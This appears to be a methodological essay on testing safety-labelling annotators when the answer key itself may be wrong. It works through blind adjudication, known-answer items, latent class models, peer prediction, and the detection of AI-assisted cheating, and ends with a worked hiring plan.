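When a yes-or-no question has a true answer and a candidate's label differs from the answer key, either the label or the key is wrong. Most qualification tests count this as the candidate's error. A tester who instead checks which is wrong will find some of the key's errors, but will miss any that every candidate shared.

### Blind adjudication

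In *blind adjudication*, a third person judges each disputed item without knowing which label came from the candidate and which from the key. An adjudicator who knows that a panel of senior physicians chose "safe" may be reluctant to overrule them. In *Eye of Judgement*, the supervisors who reviewed mismatches had set the reference answers themselves, so they could not be blind.

Suppose the answer key for a 200-item test is right on 85% of items, so it has 30 errors. A candidate who is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the key's, will disagree with the key on about 37 items. The key is wrong on about 28 of these, and the candidate is wrong on eight or nine. Correctly adjudicating these disagreements would raise the candidate's score from 81.5% to about 96%.

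Suppose an imitator is no more accurate than the key and shares 24 of its 30 errors. The two disagree on only 12 items, and each is wrong on six of them. Adjudication raises the imitator's score from 94% to 97%, still higher than the better candidate's. The adjudicator reviews only disagreements, so the 24 shared errors remain in the key.

To fix the ranking, the tester therefore has to correct the key and rescore everyone, not just adjudicate each candidate's disagreements separately. The independent candidate was right on about 23 of the 24 items that the imitator and the key both got wrong. Correcting those items in the key lowers the imitator's score to about 86%, close to the true figure.

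Sending the adjudicator only disputed items won't work if every candidate resembles the imitator, so the tester should also send some items on which the candidate and the key agree. About 13% of the imitator's 188 agreements are wrong, so a random sample of 30 would contain about four errors. Including these items also keeps the adjudicator from assuming that every item is disputed.

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, the study of Bangladesh's July uprising, reports an audit of this kind. Two senior validators who had not settled any of the disputes relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels, and their labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent. But the validators belonged to the same senior team as the people who had settled the disputes, so both groups could have misread comments in the same way.

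An adjudicator who shares the panel's errors is of little use. In the example, someone who made the same 24 mistakes as the imitator would side with the key on about 31 of the 37 disputes, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the key was nearly perfect.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a blinded test in which annotators compared an original text with an edited version, in random order. The researchers withheld which text was the original, what kind of edit they had requested and which AI models had been involved. They also mixed in control pairs so that annotators could not guess the answer from the type of pair. The researchers originally planned for two people to label each pair and a third to settle disagreements, but all three labelled every pair. This made it easier to tell a systematic disagreement from an occasional slip.

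Adjudicators should label items from scratch, because asking them to approve or reject an existing label can give false reassurance. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of an annotator who wrongly prefers the longer of two responses, and reviewers who keep approving that choice because they also like long responses. Suppose reviewers approve correct labels three times as often as wrong ones, and a label is initially as likely to be right as wrong. After three independent approvals, it has a 96% chance of being right. If the second and third reviewers always repeat the first one's verdict, the chance is only 75%.

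Yang and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also identify conditions in which a fresh label settles whether the original is correct when further approvals can't. Their method tracks how a label's correctness and the reviewers' shared bias are related. In their experiments, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking the two separately. The gain is modest for a fairly complicated method, but having adjudicators label from scratch is a simple way to get fresh labels.

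Adjudicators need a way to report that the policy is unclear, because forcing them to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" would hide the problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends inspecting mismatches even when overall agreement is good.

### Items with independently known answers

For some items, a tester can establish the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. If the item is code, the tester can run tests on it. A writer can also plant an error, such as a wrong dose, in a response known to be accurate. In medicine, later events or laboratory results may show which answer is correct.

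In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) used confirmed answers to evaluate people who classified skin lesions on a phone app. Laboratory analysis of tissue had confirmed the cancers. For harmless lesions, the answer came from tissue analysis, specialised microscopy, follow-up visits or sometimes expert consensus. Three quarters of the images people saw were training images with feedback. The rest were test images without feedback, and the app did not say in advance which kind an image was.

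Board-certified dermatologists were right 74.7% of the time on this task, so a key written by one of them would have been wrong on about a quarter of the images. The 315 people who used the app averaged about 42%, and most had no experience in dermatology. But when the researchers selected the best performers on the training images and weighted the more accurate ones more heavily, the group's combined labels were far more accurate than the dermatologists. A test of agreement with a dermatologist would have judged the same people against a much less accurate key.

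Items with known answers may not represent ordinary work. The training images were split equally among the seven types of lesion, while 60% of the test images showed ordinary moles, and cancers were more common in the collection than in real life. Reassuringly, people's average accuracy was almost the same on the training images (41.6%) and the test images (42.7%).

Errors planted in AI responses may be less representative than naturally occurring ones, because writers can plant only errors they think of, and a wrong date is much easier to plant than a subtly misleading emphasis. The supposedly clean responses may also contain real errors that nobody has noticed, and the test would then penalise candidates for finding them. For example, code can pass every test and still be insecure. A candidate who is good at finding factual errors may also be poor at recognising manipulation.

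Even with a planted change, someone may have to decide which version is better. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* gave this decision to people, because an AI model might have shared blind spots with the models being tested.

Items with known answers are especially useful for testing the panel that writes the key. A tester could mix 40 known violations into the items the panel labels. If the panel finds 36 of them, the key is probably good enough for that kind of violation. If it finds 18, agreement with the key could rank candidates in the wrong order, because the panel misses more than half of the violations, which are the items that matter most.

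### Models that treat experts as fallible

When there are no known answers, a statistical model can estimate everyone's accuracy, including the panel's, from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard model for errors in patient records. It works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
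2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how common each label is and how often each evaluator makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to reliable evaluators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem impossible to learn how accurate people are without knowing any answers, but a simple case shows how it can be done. Suppose that half of the items are unsafe, that errors are equally common on safe and unsafe items, and that evaluators err independently. Define an evaluator's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two evaluators,

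2 × agreement − 1 = skill of the first × skill of the second

Three evaluators provide three such equations, enough to find all three skills. Suppose the key and a candidate agree on 81.5% of items, the key and another evaluator on 67.5%, and the candidate and the other evaluator on 72.5%. The left-hand sides are then 0.63, 0.35 and 0.45. The square of the candidate's skill is 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so the skill is 0.9 and the accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 85% for the key and 75% for the other evaluator, so the candidate is more accurate than the key.

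The method fails if two of the three evaluators share errors. The table also includes the result for a second group, in which the imitator replaces the evaluator who is 75% accurate.

| Group | Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Key | 85% | 85% |
| | Independent candidate | 95% | 95% |
| | Other evaluator | 75% | 75% |
| Shared errors | Key | 85% | 97% |
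| | Imitator | 85% | 97% |
| | Independent candidate | 95% | 84% |

The key and the imitator agree on 94% of items, and the model can fit this only by estimating that both are very accurate. It then gives the third the lowest accuracy estimate, even though the third is actually the most accurate.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to detect or miss disease in the same patients. A model that assumed the tests erred independently overestimated the share of cases that these two tests detected, typically by about nine percentage points and sometimes by 40.

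Looking for pairs of tests that agree more than the model predicts is an unreliable way to detect shared errors. When Okkaoglu and colleagues tried it, the check identified the right pair only 12.1% of the time and wrongly pointed to the two unrelated tests 64.9% of the time. A developer who relied on this check could wrongly conclude that the two most independent evaluators had copied from each other.

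A model that assumes independence can still improve on trusting the key completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that such a model gave much better results than treating an imperfect test as perfect, even when the assumption was false.

Another design requires only two evaluators, who could be the panel and one candidate. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes this method, which Hui and Walter introduced in 1980. Both evaluators label two batches of items with different shares of unsafe ones. In each batch, the probability that both flag an item is

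P(both flag) = d₁ × d₂ × p + f₁ × f₂ × (1 − p)

where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of unsafe items that the two evaluators detect, f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates, and p is the share of items in the batch that are unsafe. Similar equations cover the other three combinations of labels. Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, each batch provides three independent pieces of information. Two batches provide six, enough to estimate two detection rates, two false-alarm rates and two values of p.

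This method also assumes that errors are independent and that each evaluator is equally accurate on both batches. A safety team could easily get batches with different shares of unsafe items by taking one from ordinary conversations and the other from deliberate attacks on the model, but evaluators probably make more mistakes on prompts written to deceive them.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that AI models on a panel make independent errors, so its method can generally narrow the answer only to a range. That assumption is unrealistic for such panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

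Filtering with these models can also remove the wrong people. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), five crowd workers labelled each item. The researchers estimated the workers' competence with a related model called MACE, and repeatedly filtered out unreliable responses until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work, but if most workers shared an error, it could remove the people who had avoided it. The final alpha is also weak evidence of quality, because the researchers kept filtering until they reached it.

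### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

*Peer prediction* rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two people whenever they agree. A better one subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so labelling everything "safe" earns nothing. For yes-or-no labels, the average reward in this version is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. This reward therefore can't distinguish shared errors from correct answers any better than kappa can.

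*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why rewarding graders for agreement above chance can encourage shared errors. Its example is students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is. If half of the essays deserve to pass, and careful graders are right 80% of the time with independent errors, they will agree on 68% of essays, 18 percentage points more than chance. Graders who all pass the longer half will agree on every essay, 50 points more than chance, and so earn nearly three times as much.

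Gao and colleagues prove that if people can observe some easy but irrelevant feature, no general-purpose scheme that uses only their own reports can guarantee that careful, honest work pays best. They cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which people coordinated on uninformative answers.

One paper proposes comparing a random share of each person's work with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat rate for the rest. It shows that this needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining the same checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes it examined. A similar system worked well over three years in a large university class. The trusted evaluators can make mistakes but must not be biased, so a panel with a consistent blind spot doesn't qualify. For a developer, a few checks by someone truly independent are probably more useful than a sophisticated method of comparing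 candidates with each other.

The *Bayesian truth serum* asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer's information score is

score = log(actual share who chose it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. For example, suppose that 30% of evaluators consider a response dangerous, but that people predicted only 15% on average. "Dangerous" then scores log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69. If 70% chose "safe" and the average prediction was 85%, "safe" scores −0.19. The minority answer therefore scores higher. Respondents can also earn points for accurate predictions.

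This might reward candidates who notice something the panel missed, which no agreement score can do. But it depends on strong assumptions about what people believe. *Eliciting health beliefs* notes that the method needs a large, well-mixed group whose members start with similar beliefs, and that having to predict other people's answers makes the task harder. A company with a dozen candidates would struggle to use it.

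In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested whether the method makes people more honest. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every "heads" they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% among people who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive a 50-cent bonus.

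The improvement is real, but the threat of detection and the bonus, rather than the formula, may explain much of it. In a similar experiment with dice, people who could see their scores were not significantly more honest than those who only knew that an algorithm was scoring them. Also, people reporting coin flips know the right answer, whereas evaluators with a shared blind spot can honestly report mistaken views.

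### Monitoring after admission

Gold items in ordinary work can reveal a decline in an annotator's agreement that the entry test could not have predicted. In the Bangladesh study, 14 people labelled nearly 200,000 comments. Each comment was labelled twice, which works out to about 28,500 labels per person. At a rate of 2%, each person would have answered about 570 gold items, or roughly 70 a month over the project's eight months. That is enough to notice if someone's agreement falls from 85% to 70%, but usually not if it falls to 80%. When an annotator failed these checks, the researchers reviewed the affected batches and relabelled them where necessary.

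Frequent checks will sometimes flag people who have done nothing wrong. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good evaluator, 46% of good evaluators will be flagged at least once in a year. It is fairer to give a flagged person more gold items than to dismiss them.

A project can also inspect finished work directly. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) checked a random 20% of every batch against the instructions and the video evidence. If more than 10% of the checked labels were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the whole batch. For a batch of 100 labels, this rule would catch 82% of batches with 20 errors and 5% of batches with five. Inspectors who look at the evidence can notice mistakes in the policy's usual interpretation that a comparison with gold labels can't reveal.

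Gold items become outdated as the work changes. During the seven weeks the Bangladesh study covered, an internet blackout ended, the government fell and floods began. AI models trained on labels from the first month lost 19 to 28 points on a 100-point accuracy score when tested on later comments. People living through the events probably adapted better, but gold items from July would not have tested how well they understood comments from late August.

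A tester can use both a fixed set of old gold items and a regularly updated set. If an evaluator's scores drop on both sets, the evaluator's work has probably got worse. If they drop only on the new items, the work may have become harder or the new key may be wrong, so the tester should send those items to a blind adjudicator before retraining anyone.

A gap between old and new items can also mean that the old answers have leaked. If a candidate matches the key on 96% of 50 old items and 78% of 50 new ones of similar difficulty, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Items that the tester has corrected are even more informative. In the earlier example, the imitator would give the old, wrong answer on about 80% of these items, and the independent candidate on about 5%. Someone who keeps giving the wrong answers from the old key has either learned that key or shares the panel's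 errors.

### Candidates who use AI

A candidate can also pass by giving the test to an AI model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI for a summarising task. AI use is harder to detect in labels than in summaries, because a label such as "safe" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

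If an AI model is more accurate than the candidate, copying its answers may improve the labels. But the developer could run the model itself for much less money, and usually hires people for judgement that doesn't depend on AI. Copying also creates shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Candidates who used different models could therefore agree on a wrong answer, and the key might contain that answer too if AI helped to write it.

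*Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a dataset of car features in advertisements, shows how an AI model's labels might serve as an answer key. The researchers had a model relabel 5,440 records and scored 44 annotators against it. They removed two annotators, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, after reviewing all of their records by hand. One or both had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel, so removing them was clearly right. But an annotator who had secretly used the same model would have received an excellent score. The researchers replaced the two annotators' labels with the model's, so the small rise in overall agreement between people and the model is not evidence of better labels.

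Zhang and colleagues adapted peer prediction to detect copying. The tester has an AI model label the items, then compares how often two people agree on the same item with how often their labels match on two different items that the model labeled the same. Someone who only copies the model will match other people about equally often in both cases, so they will score close to zero. Someone who has read the items will agree with other readers for reasons that the model's labels don't capture.

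One test of the method used real labels but replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. For preferences between AI responses, the method scored a real worker above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 68% for the Dawid–Skene model. The method works best if the tester uses the same model as the cheaters, but that model is hard to guess. People who mix their own judgement with AI answers may also escape detection. The experiment used old models, and newer ones may be harder to distinguish from people.

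People may also rely on AI suggestions without meaning to cheat, and completion times may not reveal it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, warn that labels can drift towards a model's tendencies even as agreement between annotators rises.

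The simplest protection is to hold the test in a supervised session. A tester can also include items that current models are known to get wrong, such as friendly comments full of the word "you".

### A test plan for safety labellers

Suppose a developer wants to hire people to label responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and expects 100 applicants. The existing panel is right 85% of the time. The test has 200 items in random order.

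| Part of the test | Items | Source of the answers | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known violations | 40 | Planted or independently verified | At most 7 missed |
| Known safe responses | 40 | Independently verified | At most 7 flagged |
| Ordinary responses | 100 | Three outside adjudicators | At least 88 matches |
| Repeated items | 20 | The candidate's earlier labels | At least 16 the same |

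Before anyone applies, the panel labels the first 180 items blind. Its results on the 80 items with known answers show which kinds of violation it tends to miss. Three adjudicators from outside the panel, trained only on the written policy, then label the 100 ordinary responses from scratch, and the majority label becomes the key. Adjudicating only the disagreements would save work if there were one candidate, but with 100 candidates somebody will dispute nearly every item, so the adjudicators may as well label them all. This also exposes errors that the panel shares with candidates who imitate it.

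At a minute per label, this takes the adjudicators five hours in total. The candidates will spend about 330 hours on the test, and the developer should pay them for that time.

If each adjudicator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 97% of items. The next table shows how often three types of candidate would pass this test and how often they would pass one that used only the 100 ordinary responses and the panel's own key. It assumes errors are equally common on safe and unsafe items.

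| Candidate | Passes with the panel's key | Passes the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95% accurate | 6% | 92% |
| Imitator of the panel, 85% accurate | 99% | 6% |
| Careless, 70% accurate | Almost never | Almost never |

The result depends on how independent the adjudicators are of the panel. If they trained alongside the panel or all share its professional habits, the new key will repeat many of the old errors.

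Outside adjudicators may also overrule the panel because they don't know about an unwritten rule, so the person responsible for the policy should review every item on which the two groups disagree. If that person prefers the panel's label, the developer should add the missing rule to the policy and give candidates the revised version before the test. If the adjudicators can't agree because the policy is ambiguous, the item shouldn't count towards anyone's score.

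After hiring, the developer makes 2% of each person's work gold items, half of them borderline. Each month, an outside adjudicator also relabels a random sample of finished work, including items on which all the evaluators agreed. Anyone whose scores fall takes another 50 gold items in a supervised session. The adjudicator then checks the items that person got wrong before the developer decides whether to retrain them.
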